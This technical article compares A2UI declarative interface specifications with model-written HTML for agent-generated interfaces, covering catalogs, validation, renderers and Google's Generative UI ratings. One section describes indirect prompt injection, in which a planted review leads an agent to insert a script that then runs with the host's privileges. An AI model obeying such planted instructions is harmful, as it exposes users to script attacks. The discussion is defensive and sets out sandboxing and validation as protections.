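# Declarative component specifications and executable code for agent-generated interfaces

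## Two ways for an agent to produce an interface

A generative user interface, or generative UI, is an interface that a language model composes at the time of use. The model usually works inside an AI agent, a program that lets it call tools and carry out tasks for someone. An agent can supply a form, chart or control panel in two ways. It can send a declarative specification, which is data that names components, such as a text field or a button, and gives their properties and arrangement. Or it can send executable interface code, such as HTML with JavaScript or React, which runs when the interface appears.

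Either way, the agent's output reaches the user through a host, the application that displays the interface and controls what may appear in it, such as a chat assistant or a company's internal portal. A host that accepts specifications keeps a component catalog, which lists the components an agent may request and the properties each accepts. The host's renderer turns the specification into visible controls. A host that accepts code usually runs it in a browser frame with restricted access to the rest of the application.

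### Why text replies are clumsy

In December 2025 Google released A2UI, an open format for declarative specifications. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) argues for the format using the example of a restaurant booking. A user asks for a table for two, and the agent asks which day, then what time. The user suggests 7 p.m., which is full, and has to ask what is free. The agent then lists seven available times in a sentence. After eight messages, no table has been booked. A form with a date picker, a time selector and a submit button would have settled it in one step, and the selector would have returned an exact time instead of the user's "Maybe 7p".

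Text is also poor for comparing options. Someone choosing between five phone contracts wants to sort columns and tick boxes, which a paragraph doesn't allow. Wang and Tian (2026), two engineers at Google Cloud, point out that until recently agents had no standard way to put a date picker or a map inside a chat. They could return text or markdown, a light notation for headings, lists and tables.

There is some evidence that users prefer visual interfaces to text. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) showed human raters a model's answer in markdown beside a complete web page that a model had written for the same prompt. The raters preferred the page in 82.8% of comparisons. They saw finished pages, so waiting time did not affect their preferences. None of the alternatives used components from a catalog, so the result does not show whether specifications or code would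 be the better choice.

### From finished widgets to free code

Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* sorts the approaches by how much the agent decides. At the most controlled end, the agent selects a finished component from a fixed library and fills in its data, such as the city and temperature on a weather card. Leviathan and colleagues call this "Templated UI". With a declarative format, the agent also decides the composition, combining cards, lists and fields into a layout that no developer designed. *Portal UX Agent* (2025) uses the term "bounded generation" for a version of this. Its software turns a request in ordinary language into an arrangement of vetted components, then validates the result against a schema, a formal description of what the data may contain. At the least controlled end, the agent writes raw code. Barkai and Tarbert, who write for CopilotKit, a company that makes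 tools for such interfaces, divide the field the same way in *The State of Agentic UI* (2025).

The divisions are less clear in practice. One catalog can hold both a plain button and a complete interactive map, so an agent may compose one part of a screen from simple components and select another ready-made. Specifications can also contain some logic. *Shorter Is Not Cheaper* (Huang, 2026) describes a declarative format for animations with arithmetic, conditions and repeated steps, which a fixed runtime interprets. The two approaches differ in who supplies the instructions that the machine executes. With a specification, they all come with the host and the agent only chooses among behaviours that the host's developers wrote, whereas with code the agent supplies some of the instructions itself.

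### The same button in both forms

Suppose the booking agent has a time and a party size and now needs the user to confirm. In the syntax of A2UI version 0.9, the button looks like this:

```json
[
  {
    "id": "confirm-label",
    "component": "Text",
    "text": "Confirm booking"
  },
  {
    "id": "confirm-btn",
    "component": "Button",
    "child": "confirm-label",
    "action": {
      "event": {
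        "name": "confirm_booking",
        "context": {
          "time": {"path": "/reservationTime"},
          "size": {"path": "/partySize"}
        }
      }
    }
  }
]
```

The `child` property attaches the label to the button. The `path` entries point to values in the data model, where A2UI stores what an interface displays or collects, separately from the layout. When the user clicks, the renderer looks up the two values and sends them to the agent in a message named `confirm_booking`. According to A2UI's *Handling User Actions*, a button can instead call a function on the user's device, such as one that opens a link, but only if the renderer already has that function.

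Here is the same button as code:

```html
<button id="confirm">Confirm booking</button>
<script>
  document.getElementById("confirm").addEventListener("click", () => {
    fetch("/confirm-booking", {
      method: "POST",
      body: JSON.stringify({ time: "7:00 PM", size: 4 })
    });
  });
</script>
```

The user might see no difference. The host is in a very different position in the two cases.

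With the specification, the host can validate the data against its catalog before it draws anything. Under the A2UI protocol (2025), the host can check that it offers `Text` and `Button`, that each has its required properties, that `confirm-label` refers to an existing component, and that the catalog allows any function the agent invokes. The host can finish checking references only when the whole message has arrived, but A2UI lets a renderer start earlier and draw placeholders for the missing parts. If validation fails, the renderer can return an error that gives the location of the fault, and the agent can send a corrected version. Because the event name is in a plain field, a host could also add its own rule to refuse any event it does not recognise.

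None of these checks verifies that a button's label describes its action. If the label were changed from "Confirm booking" to "See other times" and nothing else changed, the button would still pass every check.

With the HTML, the host can parse the markup, find a button with a certain label and search the script for forbidden calls. But it cannot in general predict everything the script will do from its text. A script can assemble a destination address while it runs, or change the button's label after the host has inspected it. The host could remove all scripts, but then the button would do nothing. It could also test the page first. Huang tested generated pages in order to score them, loading each in an automated browser with the network blocked and recording any errors. But a test reveals only the behaviour it triggers, so hosts that accept outside code rely heavily on confining it while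 it runs.

### Two attacks and two means of containment

*Prompt injection* happens when a model follows instructions in material it reads as if they came from its user or operator. For example, the booking agent might read a restaurant review containing an instruction to add a certain script to the booking page. In *LLM01*, the security foundation OWASP calls this the indirect form, because the attacker plants the text in an outside source instead of sending it to the model directly. OWASP put prompt injection first in its August 2026 ranking of risks in language-model applications, although it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to block such attacks, though it could also mean that the threat is smaller.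 OWASP advises teams to assume that the model will eventually follow a planted instruction and to limit what its output can reach, which is sound advice in either case.

*Cross-site scripting*, or XSS, is much older and does not require AI. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Flaw* defines it as the injection of malicious scripts into otherwise benign and trusted websites. These scripts can do damage because browsers identify a page by its origin (the protocol, host name and port it came from) and let scripts in the page use whatever that origin is allowed to use. A hostile script in a bank's page can read the account details on the screen and send requests in the customer's name.

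The two can combine when a planted review leads the model to write a script and the host inserts the model's HTML directly into its own page, where the script runs with the host's privileges. Google Cloud calls this "UI injection". It requires failures in both the model and the host. OWASP's 2026 list has a separate entry for the host's failure, "improper output handling", according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

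A *sandboxed iframe* is a browser frame that runs a page with restricted access to the surrounding application. WHATWG's *The iframe element*, part of the HTML standard, defines these restrictions. With the bare `sandbox` attribute, the browser treats the content as coming from an origin of its own and blocks scripts, forms and popups, so the HTML button above would appear but do nothing. The host can restore individual abilities with keywords such as `allow-scripts`, which would let the button's script run. Combining `allow-scripts` with `allow-same-origin` is dangerous if the framed page has the same origin as the host's page, because the framed page can then remove its own sandbox attribute and reload without restrictions. The standard advises serving potentially hostile files from a separate domain.

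A *content security policy* is a list of rules that a server sends with a page and the browser enforces. The rules limit where the page may load scripts and other resources from, and whether it may run scripts written directly in its HTML. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026) recommends it as an additional layer, "not intended as a first line of defense", because it reduces the harm an injected script can do but does not replace checking the input.

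Both mechanisms restrict what code can do. Neither has any bearing on whether the words in the frame are true.

### Who wrote the interface

How much checking and confinement an interface needs depends on its author as well as its format.

A model that the host operates may write the interface. The host then chooses the model, writes its instructions and can have it try again after an error. Nobody involved wishes the user harm, so the dangers are mistakes and prompt injection, and the host can reduce the risk of injection by controlling what the model reads. A model that sees only the host's own price list and the user's request gives an outside attacker very little opportunity to inject instructions. If the same model reads the open web, any page it visits may influence the code it writes.

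A remote agent runs outside the host, often at another organisation, and the host receives its output over a network without seeing the instructions or data behind it. Its operator may be careless or dishonest, or an intruder may control the server. The agent's HTML could be deliberately malicious even if no one has injected anything into the model. Google built A2UI largely for this case. Hosts had usually put the remote party's HTML in an iframe, which Google describes as heavy, visually out of place and complicated at the security boundary.

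A specification from a remote agent carries risks too. A mislabelled button is probably an error if the host's own model produced it, but a remote agent may have mislabelled it to trick the user. Data can also leak from the interface to remote agents. A2UI has an option that attaches an interface's whole data model to each message the renderer sends. This is convenient when there is one agent inside the host, but an intermediary that passes messages to several agents must first remove any data that does not belong to the recipient. Otherwise, in A2UI's example, a weather agent could read data from a banking interface.

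Sometimes the agent delivers code that a human developer wrote. In MCP Apps, an extension of a widely used protocol for connecting models to tools, a tool server typically supplies HTML that its developers built in advance, and the host shows it in a sandboxed iframe. Because this code exists before the conversation begins, the host can review it, approve a particular version and compare later copies with that version, which it cannot do for a page that a model has just written. A planted instruction cannot rewrite the code, but it can alter the data that the agent passes to it, and code that inserts this data into the page unsafely has an ordinary XSS flaw. The developer may also be untrustworthy, and approval gives little protection if the host accepts the next version without reviewing it.

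### Four criteria

The choice between specifications and code turns on expressiveness, visual consistency, reliability and cost, and injection risk.

Expressiveness is the range of interfaces an agent can produce. An agent that writes code can produce anything a browser can run, while one that writes a specification can use only the components in the catalog. If the catalog has no seating plan, and no parts from which to build one, the booking agent cannot show one. *ABRA* (2026), a paper on interfaces for communicating with agents, notes that richer interactions often require the host's developers to add components or application logic. It also finds generated code rigid, because the code fixes what each manipulation means, and changing that requires generating the interface again.

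Consistency is how closely the interface matches the rest of the host in appearance and behaviour, including its support for screen readers. According to A2UI's own comparison, the host controls the styling of an A2UI interface, while in MCP Apps the remote server does. A company that supplies an interface to someone else's chat assistant may prefer to keep its own look rather than match the host's.

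An interface is reliable if it appears and works. *TaskArtisan* (2026), a paper on reusable generated widgets, describes direct code generation as flexible but sometimes unreliable, and Leviathan and colleagues report that their pages often take a minute or two. Huang's case for specifications is that a shorter output should take less time and fewer tokens (the units of text a model generates), and that a constrained format should fail less often. Either expectation could be wrong even if the other is right. A model may reason at length before it writes a short answer, and it may make mistakes in an unfamiliar format that it would not make in HTML. Token use, speed and reliability therefore each need a separate test.

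Injection risk is what an attacker could do by planting text where the model will read it, or by running the remote agent. Google's launch announcement for A2UI makes the defensible claim that a catalog of approved components helps reduce this risk. Google Cloud overstates the protection when it calls A2UI "inherently secure" on the grounds that it transmits data and no code. The renderer is a program, and if it pastes a label into the page as raw HTML, a script inside that label will run.

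## A2UI: interfaces described from an approved component catalog

Google made A2UI public in December 2025 as an early-stage format and released version 1.0 on 11 November 2026. *A2UI 1.0* (Motwani, 2026) describes it as the first stable version. The confirmation button shown earlier used version 0.9 syntax. In version 1.0, `@path` replaces `path` for references to the data model, and `@call` replaces `call` for function calls. Because A2UI now reserves the @ sign for its own instructions, ordinary data can contain a field called `path` without the renderer treating it as a reference.

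The messages are in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and can be sent over any channel that delivers them in order. Order matters because a renderer cannot edit a form it has not yet created. InfoQ (2026) lists several suitable channels, including A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools.

### From an empty surface to a submitted booking

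A *surface* is an area of the host's screen that holds one tree of components. The booking agent opens one with a `createSurface` message:

```json
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "createSurface": {
    "surfaceId": "booking",
    "catalogId": "basic"
  }
}
```

Later messages use the `surfaceId` to identify the surface they change. Each `surfaceId` must be unique for as long as the renderer runs, so an agent that tries to create `booking` a second time without deleting the original gets an integrity error. The `catalogId` sets the surface's default catalog. A2UI publishes a general-purpose one called the basic catalog. Its identifier is a long string formatted as a web address, which the examples here shorten to `basic`.

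An `updateComponents` message then supplies the controls:

```json
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "updateComponents": {
    "surfaceId": "booking",
    "components": [
      {"id": "root", "component": "Column",
       "children": ["date", "time", "size", "book"]},
      {"id": "date", "component": "DateTimeInput",
       "value": {"@path": "/booking/date"},
       "enableDate": true, "enableTime": false,
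       "@accessibility": {"label": "Date of booking"}},
      {"id": "time", "component": "ChoicePicker",
       "variant": "mutuallyExclusive",
       "options": [
         {"label": "6:30 PM", "value": "18:30"},
         {"label": "8:15 PM", "value": "20:15"}
       ],
       "value": {"@path": "/booking/time"}},
      {"id": "size", "component": "TextField",
       "label": "Party size", "variant": "number",
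       "value": {"@path": "/booking/size"}}
    ]
  }
}
```

The column lists a fourth child, `book`, that has not arrived yet. The renderer can draw the three fields and leave a placeholder for the button, which the agent sends in a second `updateComponents` message along with its label. This is the button's entry in the list:

```json
{
  "id": "book",
  "component": "Button",
  "child": "book-label",
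  "@checks": [{
    "condition": {
      "@call": "required",
      "args": {"value": {"@path": "/booking/time"}}
    },
    "message": "Choose a time."
  }],
  "action": {
    "event": {
      "name": "book_table",
      "context": {
        "date": {"@path": "/booking/date"},
        "time": {"@path": "/booking/time"},
        "size": {"@path": "/booking/size"}
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The check disables the button until the user has chosen a time. The fields are still empty at this point, so the agent fills in what it already knows from the conversation:

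```json
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "updateDataModel": {
    "surfaceId": "booking",
    "path": "/booking",
    "value": {"date": "2026-12-11", "time": [], "size": "2"}
  }
}
```

This replaces whatever is stored at `/booking`, or creates it if nothing is there. Setting a value to `null` would delete it.

The user changes the party size to four, picks 8:15 and presses the button. The renderer looks up the three paths and sends the agent this message:

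```json
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "action": {
    "name": "book_table",
    "surfaceId": "booking",
    "sourceComponentId": "book",
    "timestamp": "2026-12-07T18:04:00Z",
    "context": {
      "date": "2026-12-11",
      "time": ["20:15"],
      "size": "4"
    }
  }
}
```

The time comes back as a list because a `ChoicePicker` can also accept several answers, and the party size comes back as text because a text field stores what the user typed. The agent has to convert both, but it does not have to interpret a reply like "Maybe 7p". It should also check both values again, because A2UI describes the renderer's checks as a convenience for the user and makes the agent responsible for data integrity. Someone may have taken the table in the meantime, or a faulty or hostile client could send a party size of 400.

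After making the booking, the agent can send `deleteSurface` with the same ID to remove the form, or update the components to show a confirmation. Version 1.0 also lets an agent put the components and the starting data inside `createSurface`, so a small form needs only one message.

### Why the list is flat

A2UI puts every component in one list, and parents refer to their children by ID. The specification's term for this is "adjacency list". In HTML, a column's fields would be nested inside the column.

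The format suits language models because they produce output incrementally. In the flat list, each component is complete when its own closing bracket arrives, whereas a nested column would stay incomplete until the model had written every field inside it. The renderer stores components by ID, in whatever order they arrive, and starts drawing when it has the one called `root`.

A renderer processes only whole messages, and a message isn't complete until its list of components ends. To show components one at a time, an agent has to split the list over several messages or have software do so. A2UI's kit for agent developers includes a parser for this. According to InfoQ, the parser reads the model's unfinished output, repairs it where necessary and passes components on as they arrive.

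IDs also make small changes cheap. Suppose the user moves the booking to Saturday, when the restaurant has other times free. The agent sends another `updateComponents` message containing only this:

```json
{"id": "time", "component": "ChoicePicker",
 "variant": "mutuallyExclusive",
 "options": [
   {"label": "5:45 PM", "value": "17:45"},
   {"label": "9:00 PM", "value": "21:00"}
 ],
 "value": {"@path": "/booking/time"}}
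```

The new picker replaces the old one, and the rest of the form stays as it was. The data model still holds the party size the user typed and the old choice of 8:15, which is not on Saturday's list. A careful agent would clear the old time with an `updateDataModel` message, because the `required` check tests only that some value is present.

With the flat list, a component can refer to another that never arrives. A validator can catch this error only if it can identify which properties hold IDs, so A2UI requires catalog authors to give those properties the type `ComponentId` or `ChildList`. If an author declares one as ordinary text, the validator doesn't look for the component.

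### Values, templates and what the model sees

Input controls and the data model update each other. When the user types in the party-size field, the renderer immediately writes the new value to `/booking/size` and updates any other component that displays the value at that path. A heading could change to "Table for 4" without the agent's involvement. Typing alone sends nothing to the agent, except through functions that run on the agent's side, which are described below.

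Data can also determine how many components appear. To show forty restaurants, an agent defines one card as a template and points a list at an array in the data model, and the renderer copies the card for each entry. In the card, a path without a leading slash, such as `name`, refers to a field of the current restaurant, while `/city` refers to a field at the top level of the data model.

The model therefore does not need to handle the data its interface displays. It can write the template and let ordinary server software insert the forty records. Motwani goes further and says that because of this kind of binding "sensitive values never reach the model". That can be true of values the server displays, but not necessarily of values the user enters. A2UI's own sample code for handling a reservation turns the submitted time and party size into a sentence and passes it to the model. To keep a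 card number from the model, a developer has to process its submission in conventional code.

### What a catalog contains

A catalog is a schema, itself written in JSON. A2UI's *Catalogs* shows how to define a component, using a flight card for a travel company. A card for the booking agent's restaurants could follow the same pattern:

```json
"RestaurantCard": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
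    "component": {"const": "RestaurantCard"},
    "name": {"$ref": "common_types.json#/$defs/DynamicString"},
    "rating": {"$ref": "common_types.json#/$defs/DynamicNumber"},
    "buttons": {"$ref": "common_types.json#/$defs/ChildList"}
  },
  "required": ["component", "name"],
  "allowedParents": ["Column", "List"]
}
```

`DynamicString` accepts fixed text, a reference to the data model or a function call that produces text. `ChildList` lets the agent put buttons on the card. The card may appear only in a column or a list, and it must have a name. The host's developers define the card's appearance separately, in the framework their application uses, and register it with the renderer under the same name.

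A catalog may also contain instructions in ordinary language, such as a rule to format prices as currency. A2UI's software adds these to the model's prompt along with the component descriptions.

The basic catalog has 18 components. Seven arrange or group other components (rows, columns, lists, cards, tabs, dividers and dialog windows), five display text or media, and six take input. A host can use the catalog as it is, restyle it, add to it or replace it. Most production applications are expected to define their own catalogs.

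#### Functions and permissions

The basic catalog also has 14 functions. They format numbers and dates, test input, combine conditions and open links.

Version 1.0 lets the agent call some of the host's functions directly, without waiting for the user to press anything. The catalog defines who may call each function, and by default only the renderer may. An agent cannot open a link on its own, because that must follow a user's gesture such as a click. The catalog is therefore a list of permissions as well as components, and a host needs to think more carefully about including a function that saves a file or reads a location than one that formats a date.

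The interface can also call functions on the agent's server. In Motwani's example, a reservation picker does this to check availability immediately. To determine where a function runs, the renderer looks up its name in the host's catalog. If the name is not there, the renderer treats the function as the agent's and sends the call over the network.

This convenience weakens two properties that A2UI had in version 0.9. First, the renderer no longer treats an unfamiliar function name as an error in itself. It sends a misspelled check such as `emial` to the agent, which should reply that it has no such function, and the field then counts as invalid. Second, and more importantly, the agent can use one of its own functions to check a text field. If that function takes the field's value as an argument, the value would leave the device before the user submits the form. A host that shows forms from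 remote agents may want to restrict such calls.

#### Agreeing on a catalog

The renderer sends the agent a list of the catalogs it supports, and the agent chooses from that list. If the agent can't use any of them, it sends no interface. Over A2A, the renderer includes the list with every message, and A2UI's *v1.0 A2A Extension* forbids an agent from sending A2UI in reply to a message without it.

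The agent and renderer normally exchange only the catalog's identifier, so each must already have the catalog. The identifier resembles a web address, but the catalog need not be available there. If an agent accepts *inline catalogs*, the renderer can send it the full definitions. The two copies can differ even when their identifiers match. If a host added a required property without changing the identifier, it would start rejecting messages that are valid under the agent's copy.

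One surface can mix components from different catalogs. A sales dashboard might take its text and layout from the basic catalog and a bar chart from a company's own catalog, with an `@catalogId` on the chart. If the surface has no default catalog, renderers reject any component without an `@catalogId`, even if they support only one catalog.

### A request the renderer rejects

Say the restaurant's brand colour is red and the agent tries to apply it to the button:

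```json
{
  "id": "book",
  "component": "Button",
  "child": "book-label",
  "backgroundColor": "#B00020",
  "action": {"event": {"name": "book_table"}}
}
```

The catalog gives `Button` no such property, and version 1.0 doesn't allow properties that the schema leaves out. The renderer replies with an error:

```json
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "error": {
    "code": "VALIDATION_FAILED",
    "surfaceId": "booking",
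    "path": "/components/0/backgroundColor",
    "message": "Button has no property 'backgroundColor'."
  }
}
```

The agent's software can pass this error to the model for correction. An unknown component type fails validation in the same way. Misplaced components have separate error codes, `UNALLOWED_PARENT` and `UNALLOWED_CHILD`, so the error for a valid menu item outside a menu identifies its placement as the problem.

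How much of the form the user loses depends on how the agent divided it into messages. Each message takes effect as a whole or not at all. When several messages arrive together over A2A, the renderer should report the faulty one and must continue processing the rest. If the agent had sent the entire form in one `createSurface` message, the red button would have kept the whole form from appearing. Since this agent sent the button separately, the date, time and party-size fields remain, with a gap beneath them until the correction arrives.

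Ideally, the error never reaches the host. InfoQ reports that the schema has been included in the model's prompt since version 0.9. A prompt can't guarantee that the model will follow the schema, so the agent's software has to check the output. A2UI's *Roadmap* says that its kits for agent developers check the output against the current state of the surface and return errors to the model before anything reaches the user's device. If the agent is remote, the host still needs its own validation because it cannot verify that the other organisation ran those checks.

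### What the host controls

A2UI keeps an interface consistent with its surroundings by letting the host control its styling. An agent can ask for a `primary` button, but the host decides what that button looks like. Version 1.0 extended the host's control by removing the theme settings that had let an agent propose a brand colour.

The agent sends the same description to every platform, and A2UI's *Basic Catalog Implementation Guide v1.0* recommends how a renderer should draw each component. The renderer should use the platform's own date picker for `DateTimeInput`, so the booking form on an iPhone shows a control the user knows from other apps. The party-size field, with its `number` variant, typically brings up a numeric keyboard on a phone. A dialog appears as a centred window on a desktop and as a sheet or full screen on a phone.

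The guide also covers problems with layouts that nobody has seen in advance. It gives spacing to visible components but not to invisible containers, because a deeply nested form would fill up with blank space if every row and column added its own. Text takes its colour from whatever surrounds it, so a label stays readable on a dark button. For cards inside cards, the guide suggests outlines and transparent backgrounds, which keep the cards distinct at any depth.

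These measures keep the components consistent but can't guarantee a well-designed interface, because the agent still chooses the wording, the order, the heading levels and which button is prominent. A form with four primary buttons and the date at the bottom would pass validation unless the catalog had a rule against it. Version 1.0 also has an optional field for extra information about a component, and A2UI mentions styling overrides as one possible use. A renderer may ignore extensions it doesn't recognise, so the host gives up control of styling only if its developers add support for an extension that overrides it.

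The agent and the renderer also share responsibility for accessibility. The agent can give a component an accessible label and description, which the renderer must pass to the platform's assistive technology. If the agent gives none, the renderer must derive defaults from the visible text. In the booking form, the date picker has no visible label, so a screen reader relies on "Date of booking" from the `@accessibility` field. An explicit label takes precedence over the visible one, so the two can disagree. Google's announcement lists accessibility among the additions in 1.0, but 0.9.1 already had a field for these attributes.

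This is a considerable advantage over generated code for a host with well-made components. The host's developers can test one date picker with a screen reader and use it in every form any agent sends, whereas a model that writes HTML may build the picker differently each time.

### A seat map that is not in the catalog

Now suppose the restaurant lets guests choose their table, and the agent tries to show a floor plan where they can tap the one they want. The basic catalog has no floor plan component. It also has no drawing surface and no way to place something at a given point, so the agent can't build a true floor plan from smaller parts. The agent can approximate one or use text instead, or the host can add the missing component.

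#### Approximating it

The agent could lay out the tables as a grid, with a column of rows and a button for each table. With nested templates it needs to define the button only once:

```json
{
  "id": "table-button",
  "component": "Button",
  "child": "table-number",
  "@checks": [{
    "condition": {"@path": "free"},
    "message": "This table is taken."
  }],
  "action": {
    "event": {
      "name": "choose_table",
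      "context": {"table": {"@path": "number"}}
    }
  }
}
```

If the data marks a table as unavailable, the check fails and the renderer disables its button. The user can see which tables are available and choose one, but can't see that table 9 is next to the kitchen door unless the agent adds that in words. Because none of the 14 basic functions writes to the data model, a button doesn't stay highlighted after the user presses it, so the agent has to respond to each press with an update that shows the choice. Checkboxes would keep their state, but they would also let the user select more than one table.

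A `ChoicePicker` would let the user select a table but wouldn't show the room's layout. It displays options either as a list or as small labels that wrap at the edge of the screen, so a table's position on the screen is unrelated to its position in the room. The best approximation may simply be a picture of the floor plan with numbered tables, and below it a picker with entries such as "Table 4, by the window, seats four". The agent needs a picture of the plan, and the user has to match numbers to places, which is easy with twenty tables but tedious in a theatre with 900 seats.

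#### Adding a component

The host's developers could instead define a `SeatMap` in a catalog of their own. Its schema might accept a list of tables with their positions, and a path at which to store the user's choice. The agent's part then shrinks to a single entry:

```json
{
  "id": "map",
  "component": "SeatMap",
  "@catalogId": "dining",
  "tables": {"@path": "/tables"},
  "selected": {"@path": "/booking/table"}
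}
```

The host's code draws the room, highlights the selected table and makes the map usable from a keyboard. Writing this code is harder than writing the schema. According to A2UI, a custom component still needs an implementation on each native platform. Developers can write a web component once and use it with React, Lit and Angular, but a company that also has iPhone and Android apps may have to build the map three times. A2UI plans a set of basic drawing parts that would let developers describe a component once for all platforms. Until those parts exist, each new component has to be developed and released as a separate software project.

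Google's mapping division has done this on a larger scale. Its experimental toolkit adds an interactive map and a place-details card to the basic catalog and supplies renderers for the web, Android and iOS. Developers who install the toolkit in a host application can use the map without writing the component themselves.

A remote agent can't add components to a host's catalog. The restaurant's own app can have a `SeatMap` as soon as its developers finish one, but when the restaurant's agent appears inside another company's assistant, it can show a seat map only if that company chooses to support one. A host can also offer a component that embeds an HTML application, but this brings back executable code and the need to confine it.

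#### Falling back to text

The agent can always reply in plain text, such as "Tables 4, 9 and 12 are free at 8:15. Table 4 is by the window." Every agent needs this ability because some hosts will support none of its catalogs. *Rendering AI agent generated UI using Jetpack Compose A2UI and Koog* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes a sample app for climate data in which the Android version draws A2UI components and the versions for other platforms continue to show the agent's text replies. The *genui-a2ui* package in Lynx, ByteDance's framework for cross-platform apps, has a function that wraps an agent's plain text in a single `Text` component, so that it arrives through the same channel as everything else.

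A sentence can list three free tables, so a seat map would add little. Whether a custom component is worth building depends on how many places there are to choose from, how much their position matters and how often people will use the component. An airline that sells seats all day should build one. For a single restaurant, the numbered picture and the picker will probably be enough, and the agent can produce them today without asking anyone.

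### Versions, renderers and adopters

A2UI has changed quickly. In December 2025 the project recommended version 0.8 for production use, and by July 2026 it recommended 0.9.1. As of December 2026, 1.0 is current and 0.8 is deprecated. Hosts that adopted the format at its launch have had to migrate, and the move from 0.9 to 1.0 includes breaking changes to how catalogs define components. An agent cannot assume that a 0.9.1 renderer can process 1.0 messages. Over A2A, renderers list their catalogs separately for each protocol version, and an agent must ignore entries for versions other than the one it is using.

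A2UI has official renderers for React, Angular and Lit on the web, for Flutter on mobile, web and desktop, for SwiftUI on iOS and for Jetpack Compose on Android. Their maturity varies. The Compose renderer still used protocol version 0.9.1 when 1.0 came out, although its own release was numbered 1.0.0-alpha01. The package that Flutter (2026) published on 28 October supports protocol 1.0 but is labelled as work in progress (0.0.1-wip003).

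Motwani names Atlassian, Alation, Bloomberg and ByteDance as companies building with A2UI. Atlassian is bringing it to Jira, its work-tracking software. When an agent there lacks a detail or needs a decision, it will put an interactive card in the work item for the team to answer. Alation, which makes data-management software, uses A2UI for feeds of charts and figures. The same feed can appear in Alation's product and inside the assistant Claude with a nearly identical layout.

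Google offers A2UI in Gemini Enterprise, its assistant for companies, where customers can register their own agents. Google Cloud documents two catalogs for it, the basic one and a richer one that follows Google's Material design guidelines. 凤凰网's *谷歌A2UI 1.0发布* (2026), a Chinese news report from the day after the release, says that Gemini Enterprise supported version 0.9.1. It also says that ByteDance's renderer for Lynx, released in June, supported 0.9 while ByteDance worked with the A2UI team on 1.0. So the specification is stable, but in November 2026 at least two of its most prominent deployments still used 0.9 or 0.9.1.

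## Google's Generative UI: the model writes the whole web page

A model that writes code can draw the restaurant's seat map even if no one has added one to a catalog. Leviathan and colleagues at Google Research built a system that works this way for any request. It answers a prompt with a complete web page, which the user's browser runs as the model wrote it, apart from some automatic repairs. In November 2025 Google began offering the system in the Gemini app, as an experiment called dynamic view, and to paying US subscribers in Google Search. In *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), Google promised it free to all Search users that summer. The announcement also mentions "assembling components", so the newer version may not write every page from scratch.

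### From a prompt to a working page

The model receives the user's request and a long set of instructions. Leviathan and colleagues published an example of about 3,000 words from an early prototype. What they call its core philosophy, stated at the start, is to build an interactive application even when a sentence would answer the request. A user who asks the time should get a running clock, and one who types "ant colony" should get a simulation with sliders for the number of ants and food sources. The instructions also forbid placeholders, so the model must leave out any button that has nothing to connect to.

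Before writing any code, the model chooses an application, plans its content and lists the facts and images it needs. It then searches the web, which it must do for questions about particular people, places or events. Finally, it generates about a dozen ideas for features and discards the weak ones.

A server provides the tools. Search results go back to the model, which needs the facts to write the page. For a picture, the model in the published example writes only an address:

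```html
<img src="/gen?prompt=busy+restaurant+terrace&aspect=16:9"
     alt="A busy restaurant terrace">
```

When the page opens, the browser requests this address and the server generates the picture. A second address, `/image`, retrieves an existing picture through image search. The model saves time by not waiting for the pictures, but it can't check them for errors.

The model then writes a single HTML document that includes the styling and the JavaScript. The instructions forbid the script from accessing the surrounding window or storing data in the browser. The model may not always follow these instructions, so a host still needs a sandbox to enforce the limits. If the user asks for a change, the model writes the whole document again, whereas an A2UI agent can replace one component.

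The last component is a set of post-processors, small programs that prepare and repair the page. The published list has nine. One inserts the real access keys for services such as Google Maps, and another adds a script that reports errors from the user's browser. Most of the others fix mistakes that models often make, such as unescaped characters in HTML attributes, source citations in the middle of JavaScript, and icons that don't exist. These repairs give much weaker assurance than A2UI's validation, which tests each message against a complete schema, because post-processors catch only the kinds of mistake their developers anticipated.

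### How people rated the pages

Leviathan and colleagues tested the system on two sets of prompts. For the first, they drew 100 at random from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and removed eight that seemed nonsensical or sensitive. They chose the second 100 themselves, all requests for information, ranging from "Which phone is the best?" to a maze generator. Raters compared two results for the same prompt and preferred one or neither. Two raters judged each result.

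The alternatives were plain text, markdown, the top Google Search result and a page that a freelance web developer had made for that prompt. The developers earned $100 to $130 per page, spent about three to five hours on each and could use AI tools.

| Alternative | LMArena: generated page preferred | LMArena: alternative preferred | Information set: generated page preferred | Information set: alternative preferred |
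|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 97.0% | 3.0% | 95.5% | 3.5% |
| Markdown | 82.8% | 13.9% | 90.5% | 6.5% |
| Top search result | 90.0% | 6.7% | 73.5% | 19.0% |
| Developer's page | 35.3% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 55.5% |

In the remaining comparisons the raters had no preference. Leviathan and colleagues describe their pages as at least comparable to the experts' in half of cases, which counts the ties as well as the 35.3% that their system won. The experts' pages won more often on both sets, and a product team working for months would presumably set a higher standard than a freelancer working for an afternoon.

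The pages improved sharply between model generations. The researchers compared models using Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. On the LMArena prompts, Gemini 3 scored 1707, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1654 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1333. Model size seems to have mattered less than generation, because the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 30 points below 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.0 Flash also produced output errors 29% of the time, and the smaller 2.0 Flash-Lite 60%, while the newer models produced none. The newer models' pages may still have had faults, because Leviathan and colleagues list occasional JavaScript, CSS and HTML errors among the system's limitations.

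The long prompt made a smaller difference. Replacing it with minimal instructions lowered the score by 57 points, which means raters would choose the page made with the long prompt about 58% of the time.

The ratings don't account for the wait, which is usually a minute or two per page. Streaming cuts the wait by about half by letting the user start on a partly finished page. Few people would wait even thirty seconds for an answer to a simple question like "is 897 prime?", which was one of the prompts, however well designed the page was. The ratings also measure preference, and a rater can prefer a page that contains a mistake. Leviathan and colleagues acknowledged occasional inaccuracies when the product launched.

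### A plan before the code

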